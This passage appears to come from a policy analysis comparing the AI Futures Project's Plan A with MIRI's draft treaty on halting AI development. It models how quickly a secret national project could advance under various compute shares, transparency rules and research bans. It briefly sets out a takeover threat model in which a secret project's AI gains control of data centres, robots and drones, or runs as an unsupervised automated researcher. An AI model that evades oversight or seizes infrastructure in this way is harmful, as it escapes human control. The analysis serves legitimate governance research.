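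As the legal stock grows, the same percentage of unaccounted-for chips could supply a larger secret project. If inspectors can account for 99.9% of all chips, the remainder is 200,000 H100e when the world has 200 million, and 2 million when it has 2 billion. The co-author acknowledges that inspectors would have to cover a rising share of the world's compute to rule out a project of any given size.

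### Why would it be so slow?

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the deal starts in 2030, about a year before an unrestricted race would have produced superintelligence. Yet the secret project seems to need until about 2043 just to reach AI that beats top experts. A commenter on the announcement asked why one year of work would take more than ten years. The reply was that compute is a key driver of progress and the project would have very little of it.

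A shortage of chips holds the project back partly by slowing its research. In the growth equation, a developer with R times less compute takes R^λ times as long to make the same progress, where λ measures how well parallel effort adds up. With 30 times less compute and a λ of 0.5, research takes 5.5 times as long.

The project also has to train smaller models. With 1/30 of the training compute, it needs methods 30 times as efficient to match a leading developer's model. If a leading developer's methods become 6 times as efficient each year, a 30-fold gain takes 1.9 extra years of research at that developer's pace.

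Put together, the years a secret project needs to reach what a leading developer would have reached in one year are

years = R^λ × (1 + ln(R) / ln(6))

The table applies this to the AI Futures Project's range of sizes, assuming a λ of 0.5 and a leading developer with 15 million H100e.

| Share of world compute | H100e | Compute shortage (R) | Slowdown in research | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
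| 0.1% | 200,000 | 75x | 8.7x | 30 |
| 0.25% | 500,000 | 30x | 5.5x | 16 |
| 0.5% | 1 million | 15x | 3.9x | 10 |
| 1.4% | 2.8 million | 5.4x | 2.3x | 4.5 |

The scenario's 13 years is close to the 16 years in the second row, though the same project needs 31 years if λ is 0.7 instead of 0.5. This is only a rough check and does not reconstruct the AI Futures Project's model. It leaves out any speed-up in research as software improves, which would shorten the time in every row. It also assumes that the project's chips last. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that AI chips mostly fail after about five years, so a project that could not replace them would shrink long before year 16.

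The secret project's size matters more than any of this. Across the AI Futures Project's interval for that size, the time ranges from 4.5 to 30 years. A deal meant to last ten years is comfortable if the time is 30 years but in serious trouble if it is 4.5.

Two of the plan's co-authors have turned these uncertainties into probabilities. One gives about a 10% chance that a secret project would reach AI better than top experts, undetected, before 2040. The other, who wrote about the plan's counterintuitive insights, gives about a 20% chance of a broader event, in which a secret project overtakes the legal sector or comes close enough to force the other countries to act. Both figures are judgements that draw on a model, and the team says its members had different intuitions about secret projects while writing the plan.

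### What if the project copies legal research?

Plan A publishes most research, so a secret project could read it. The co-author estimates how much of the legal sector's progress would leak under three rules on openness:

- **Total research transparency**, the rule in the scenario, makes all training code and algorithms public. Weights and some data stay secret.
- **Filtered transparency** lets selected auditors and researchers see the methods while they live in long-term isolation. They pass on only the safety information that the parties have agreed to release.
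- **Algorithmic security** keeps the same kind of isolation but allows almost nothing out.

The co-author assumes that half of all progress comes from methods and data and half from training compute. Secret projects get the first half by learning the methods, but they get the second half only by obtaining finished models.

| Rule | Methods that leak | Weights that leak | Total progress that leaks |
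|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% |

For total transparency, the sum is 0.5 × 67% + 0.5 × 10%, or about 38%. The co-author's table labels the figures for methods as the share "defended", but the totals add up only if those figures are the share that leaks.

In the calculation above, the project with 500,000 H100e improves its methods by about 1.4x a year through its own research. If it also uses methods that leak, it reaches the same level of AI in the following times, compared with 16 years if nothing leaks.

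| Legal methods improve | 14% of methods leak | 47% leak | 67% leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x a year | 14 years | 10 | 9 |
| 3x a year | 11 | 6 | 5 |
| 6x a year | 9 | 4 | 3 |

These figures assume that the project's own findings never duplicate the ones it copies, so they somewhat overstate how useful copying would be. Even so, openness shortens the safety margin against a secret project by a few years if legal research is slow and by much more if it is fast. Under total transparency, that margin depends entirely on regulators' ability to slow algorithmic progress.

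A commenter in that thread doubted that they could. The commenter imagined a regulator with 200 staff, swamped by complaints about bias and the environment, noticing that a foreign company had published a suspiciously good paper. By the time anyone acted, everyone would have copied the technique. The commenter guessed that such regulation could at most halve the pace of progress, and that those most willing to bend the rules would gain. At half the pace, methods that would otherwise improve 6x a year would improve about 2.4x a year. With total transparency, the secret project would then need less than six years.

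The AI Futures Project had hoped that openness would slow research, since a company gains little from an invention its competitors can copy at once. One of the authors has since conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown has to come from regulators. Open research would still attract scientists who like to publish.

The project might also gain by ignoring safety rules that make legal developers less efficient. Suppose the treaty bans a method because humans can't read the reasoning of models that use it, and the method is three times as efficient as the legal alternative. Legal developers make up the difference with more chips. By using the banned method, the secret project reaches its goal more than three years sooner.

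In Plan A, however, reaching that goal does not put the project in the lead. Legal developers will have reached AI at the level of top experts in the mid-2030s, and they will have vastly more chips to run it on. The project does gain an automated researcher that nobody supervises. One of the plan's authors argues that it could not easily get the same help from legal AI systems, because inspectors would monitor what people use them for. The project takes the lead only if it goes past the ceiling that everyone else is observing, and it has to do that with at most about one four-hundredth of the world's chips.

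### Could a far more efficient method turn up?

All of these times are based on the assumption that methods improve at a steady rate. Another commenter on the announcement argued that AI researchers who can talk freely will probably find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware, which would make limits on giant data centres useless. The commenter wanted legal restrictions on sharing AI research, like those on nuclear weapons design.

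The authors replied that Plan A does include serious attempts to slow algorithmic progress. They were open to stricter limits if governments wanted them, but thought that banning discussion of ideas would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is. Elsewhere, one of them wrote that sudden leaps that need far less than frontier compute have been rare. People have long thought about brain-like designs without success, and nothing in Plan A would put more effort into finding one.

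The transformer gives some idea of how big such a leap might be. Scher and colleagues cite Ho's estimate that it cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. If the secret project with 500,000 H100e had a discovery of that size to itself, it would need about ten years instead of 16. Two such discoveries would reduce that to about four years. One would therefore use up a good part of Plan A's margin without undoing the plan.

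One participant asked what would keep the deal stable after a much larger leap, if both governments knew of an algorithm so efficient that each could run superintelligence without the other's knowledge. The deal would then depend only on each government's own fear of the technology, which is much harder to secure than agreement to mutual inspections. Alexander accepts the general point, writing that an agreement between states that don't trust each other becomes impossible once dangerous AI needs only the hardware of a university department. He therefore argues against a very long treaty, since chips and algorithms keep improving.

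### What if the treaty starts late, or collapses?

The AI Futures Project warns that secret projects become much more dangerous if the deal starts when AI can already automate research. Its scenario starts the deal about a year before AI can fully automate coding. One author thinks the plan looks very good at that point and would look even better if it began earlier.

The reason is that the project would still have its automated researchers. Suppose that when the deal begins, AI has already made a leading developer's research ten times as fast as it is today. With 30 times less compute, the secret project would work 5.5 times more slowly than that developer, but still 1.8 times as fast as a leading developer does today. The 16 years in the table would become about a year and a half.

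MIRI's draft sets its halt before automated research for a similar reason. Scher and colleagues argue that once a system can largely automate AI development, limiting training is no longer enough. The system could find algorithms that make up for the missing hardware, so governments would also have to control how people run it. Scher and colleagues think this would make the treaty far more invasive.

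Tom Davidson, of Forethought, raised a different worry about Plan A, which he calls "dry tinder". The plan builds up an enormous stock of chips and forbids developers to use them for the research that leads to an intelligence explosion. If the deal collapses, developers can redirect all of those chips to that research at once.

The size of the problem depends on how much compute the treaty allows. Suppose legal research compute grows tenfold during the deal. If it all goes back to unrestricted research, and λ is 0.5, research runs about 3.2 times as fast as when the deal began. A state's 1.3-fold advantage in effective compute at the old pace would then widen to about 2.3-fold.

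The co-author agrees that idle compute could leave the world worse off than if it had never slowed down. Plan A is therefore designed so that the new chips would not survive a collapse of the deal. The United States would build its post-deal data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. Neither country could defend data centres so close to its rival, so each would wreck its own rather than let the rival seize them. Both would be left with less compute, divided roughly as it was before the deal. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* also mentions a version in which each country holds a switch that can disable the other's new data centres.

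Nobody has tried anything like this. It requires two rivals to destroy some of the most valuable property on Earth when they trust each other least, and a state that thought it was ahead would have a strong reason to delay. A simpler variant that the AI Futures Project wants people to study would limit compute instead of algorithms. That would leave no idle chips, and the project thinks it would also be easier to enforce.

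### What would the same chips be worth under MIRI's cap?

A project with 100,000 H100e would be insignificant under Plan A but very large under MIRI's draft.

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use half of that. At that rate, 100,000 chips do about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. That is about 400 times the legal limit under MIRI's draft and about six times what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-5. In Plan A's scenario, a leading developer has 150 times as many chips, so the secret project's models are much smaller than the legal ones.

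The draft's limit on unmonitored chips helps enforce its cap on training. At the same rate, 16 H100e would need about two weeks to reach the 10²² FLOP at which monitoring starts, and about four years to reach 10²⁴.

A state would gain almost nothing by slightly exceeding MIRI's cap. If it went over by 30%, it would train a model with 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴. Methods have improved since then, but if they improved 6x a year from GPT-5's release in August 2025 to the end of 2026, the state's model would have only about a fifth of GPT-5's effective compute. It would be worse than many models that people could still legally use.

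The ban on research keeps the limits on compute effective, and Scher and colleagues give three reasons for it. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, inspectors have to watch clusters a third the size of the previous year's, and eventually home computers would be dangerous. Progress can also jump, as it did with the transformer, and the next jump might come without warning. A third reason is that designs unlike today's might need far less compute.

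Limits on chips alone could not stop banned research, because about half of the innovations that Barnett studied could have been developed on hardware that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored. Governments would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work to check compliance with the research ban. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They also want inspectors to confirm that legal training runs use only approved methods, since a new method would be evidence of banned research.

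A research ban affects a secret project in two opposite ways. First, it slows the project by leaving it nobody to copy. Under Plan A with total transparency, the project with 500,000 H100e could gain almost as much progress from copying as from its own research. Under the ban, a project has only its own research, which is slow with 100,000 H100e. By the earlier formula, its methods would improve about 1.16x a year, or roughly fourfold in a decade.

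But everyone else's methods would not improve, so every gain would add to the project's lead. If its chips lasted or it could replace them, its methods would be about 80 times as efficient as the legal ones after 30 years. Under Plan A, legal developers would be far ahead of such a project by then.

The AI Futures Project makes this argument against a full shutdown. In its 2040 scenario, negotiations about restarting AI have stalled, and a secret project with 100,000 chips has made its methods 10 to 100 times as efficient since 2030 and is a few years from fully automating research. That progress is faster than the fourfold gain above, and would require small projects to do research more efficiently than a λ of 0.5 implies. The person who described the scenario for the group wrote that it wasn't obvious "either way" how such a situation would turn out.

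The commenter on the other side of that exchange thought a shutdown would be safer against secret projects, because a superintelligence needs physical means to act. In a world with few advanced chips or robots, a secret project would have to build factories, which other countries would notice and could bomb. Under Plan A, the economy would be full of data centres, robots and drones, and the project's AI might only need to gain control of some of them. The commenter also put the chance that spies would discover a secret project at over 70%.

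Both arguments can be right, since a secret project would have a bigger lead in capability under a shutdown but fewer ways to use it. Which effect matters more depends on whether a very capable AI could do much harm through ordinary computers and people, and nobody knows whether it could.

A state could also breach MIRI's draft treaty openly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that letting chips exist leaves a short breakout time, which is the time a state needs to build dangerous AI after it stops obeying the treaty. A state with a million monitored H100e could do 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over two days if it used them all on one run. If the treaty destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, breakout might take a decade or more. The draft allows chips in order to preserve useful AI, and it relies on quick detection and a strong response.

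### Could either treaty last long enough?

Both designs are still proposals. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist, and that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to halt AI development. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and working up to the full agreement in stages. Plan A also depends on an American government changing course, and one of its authors has written that this probably won't happen.

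Verification would not be expensive, but it is less clear whether it would work. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* estimates that the initial hardware would cost a few billion dollars and that verification would add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Alexander says the technology to monitor data centres would take one or two years to get ready. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the project admits in its own assessment that many essential systems do not yet exist.

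Friedman's more basic objection is that monitoring can show whether a state has broken a rule but cannot give it a reason to keep accepting the rule when its government or the balance of power changes. He also rejects the claim that the system would work without trust, because each side would still have to trust the other's declarations, the monitoring hardware and the inspectors.

The record of arms control partly supports this view. Alexander mentions the START nuclear treaties, which lasted for decades but expired in 2026 after a suspension over the war in Ukraine, and the Iran nuclear deal, which barely lasted two years. One of Plan A's authors puts the chance that an AI deal would collapse or seriously degrade within ten years at about 50%. That is higher than any of the team's estimates of the chance that a secret project would succeed.

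The halt in MIRI's draft is therefore more likely to fail the longer it has to last. If the risk stayed at 50% a decade, a halt would have about a one-in-eight chance of lasting 30 years. The co-author gives this as a reason to prefer Plan A to a complete stop. The same person guesses that the chance of a great future is 95% if the world carries out a ten-year Plan A well, 50% after a ten-year slowdown enforced by crude compute caps, and 20% with no slowdown.

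People who favour a long halt dispute the 50%. They argue that a world serious enough to dismantle its chip factories would not quickly go back to racing, and that rebuilding the factories would take 10 to 20 years, leaving time to negotiate again. MIRI's draft wouldn't dismantle the factories, so it would get only part of this benefit.

### Which rules make a small lead worth less?

For a state that exceeds the limit by 30%, what matters most is how far the cap is below the level needed to automate research. GPT-5 did not automate OpenAI's research, and it took about 66 times as much compute as MIRI's draft would allow. If methods have improved 6x a year since its release, the cap is still about sixfold below GPT-5's level at the end of 2026. A 30% breach would use up about 15% of that buffer on a logarithmic scale. Fully automated research presumably needs more than GPT-5's level, so the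 real buffer is larger.

A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP offers no such protection. It is above GPT-5's training compute, and a model trained with that much compute and the latest methods might come quite close to automating research. Whether exceeding the cap by 30% mattered would then depend on exactly how much compute it takes to automate research.

Any buffer shrinks as methods improve. A sixfold buffer lasts a year if methods improve 6x a year, and more than four years if research limits hold improvement to 1.5x a year. A low cap without research limits would have to keep falling, as Barnett argued. MIRI's draft allows governments to change its thresholds after the treaty takes effect.

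Unlike a cap on single training runs, limits on research compute could keep research too slow for a small lead to widen. One contributor to the AI Futures Project's discussion favours this approach and calls it Plan A\*. Algorithms would keep improving, but governments would restrict the supply of chips so heavily that progress slowed. The contributor thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

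That estimate assumes that experiments are a bottleneck, which nobody has established. Restrictions on everyone else's chips would help a secret project, because its small stock would be a larger share of the total. For example, a million secret H100e would be 0.5% of a total of 200 million, but 5% of a total of 20 million.

If a declared developer that exceeds the cap has to publish its training methods within a month, copying would remove its lead in methods at a rate of about 12 a year, compared with 3 a year for a four-month lag. Research would then have to run about 20 times as fast as today, instead of five times, before the lead could grow. The developer would keep little advantage beyond its extra chips.

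However, openness helps a secret project. If legal methods improve 1.5x a year, total transparency delays a project with 500,000 H100e about five years less than algorithmic security does. The co-author accepts the shorter delay partly because total transparency lets outsiders check whether legal AI is safe. The co-author estimates that 90% of the safety-relevant information would reach the wider world under total transparency, 40% under filtered transparency and none under algorithmic security.
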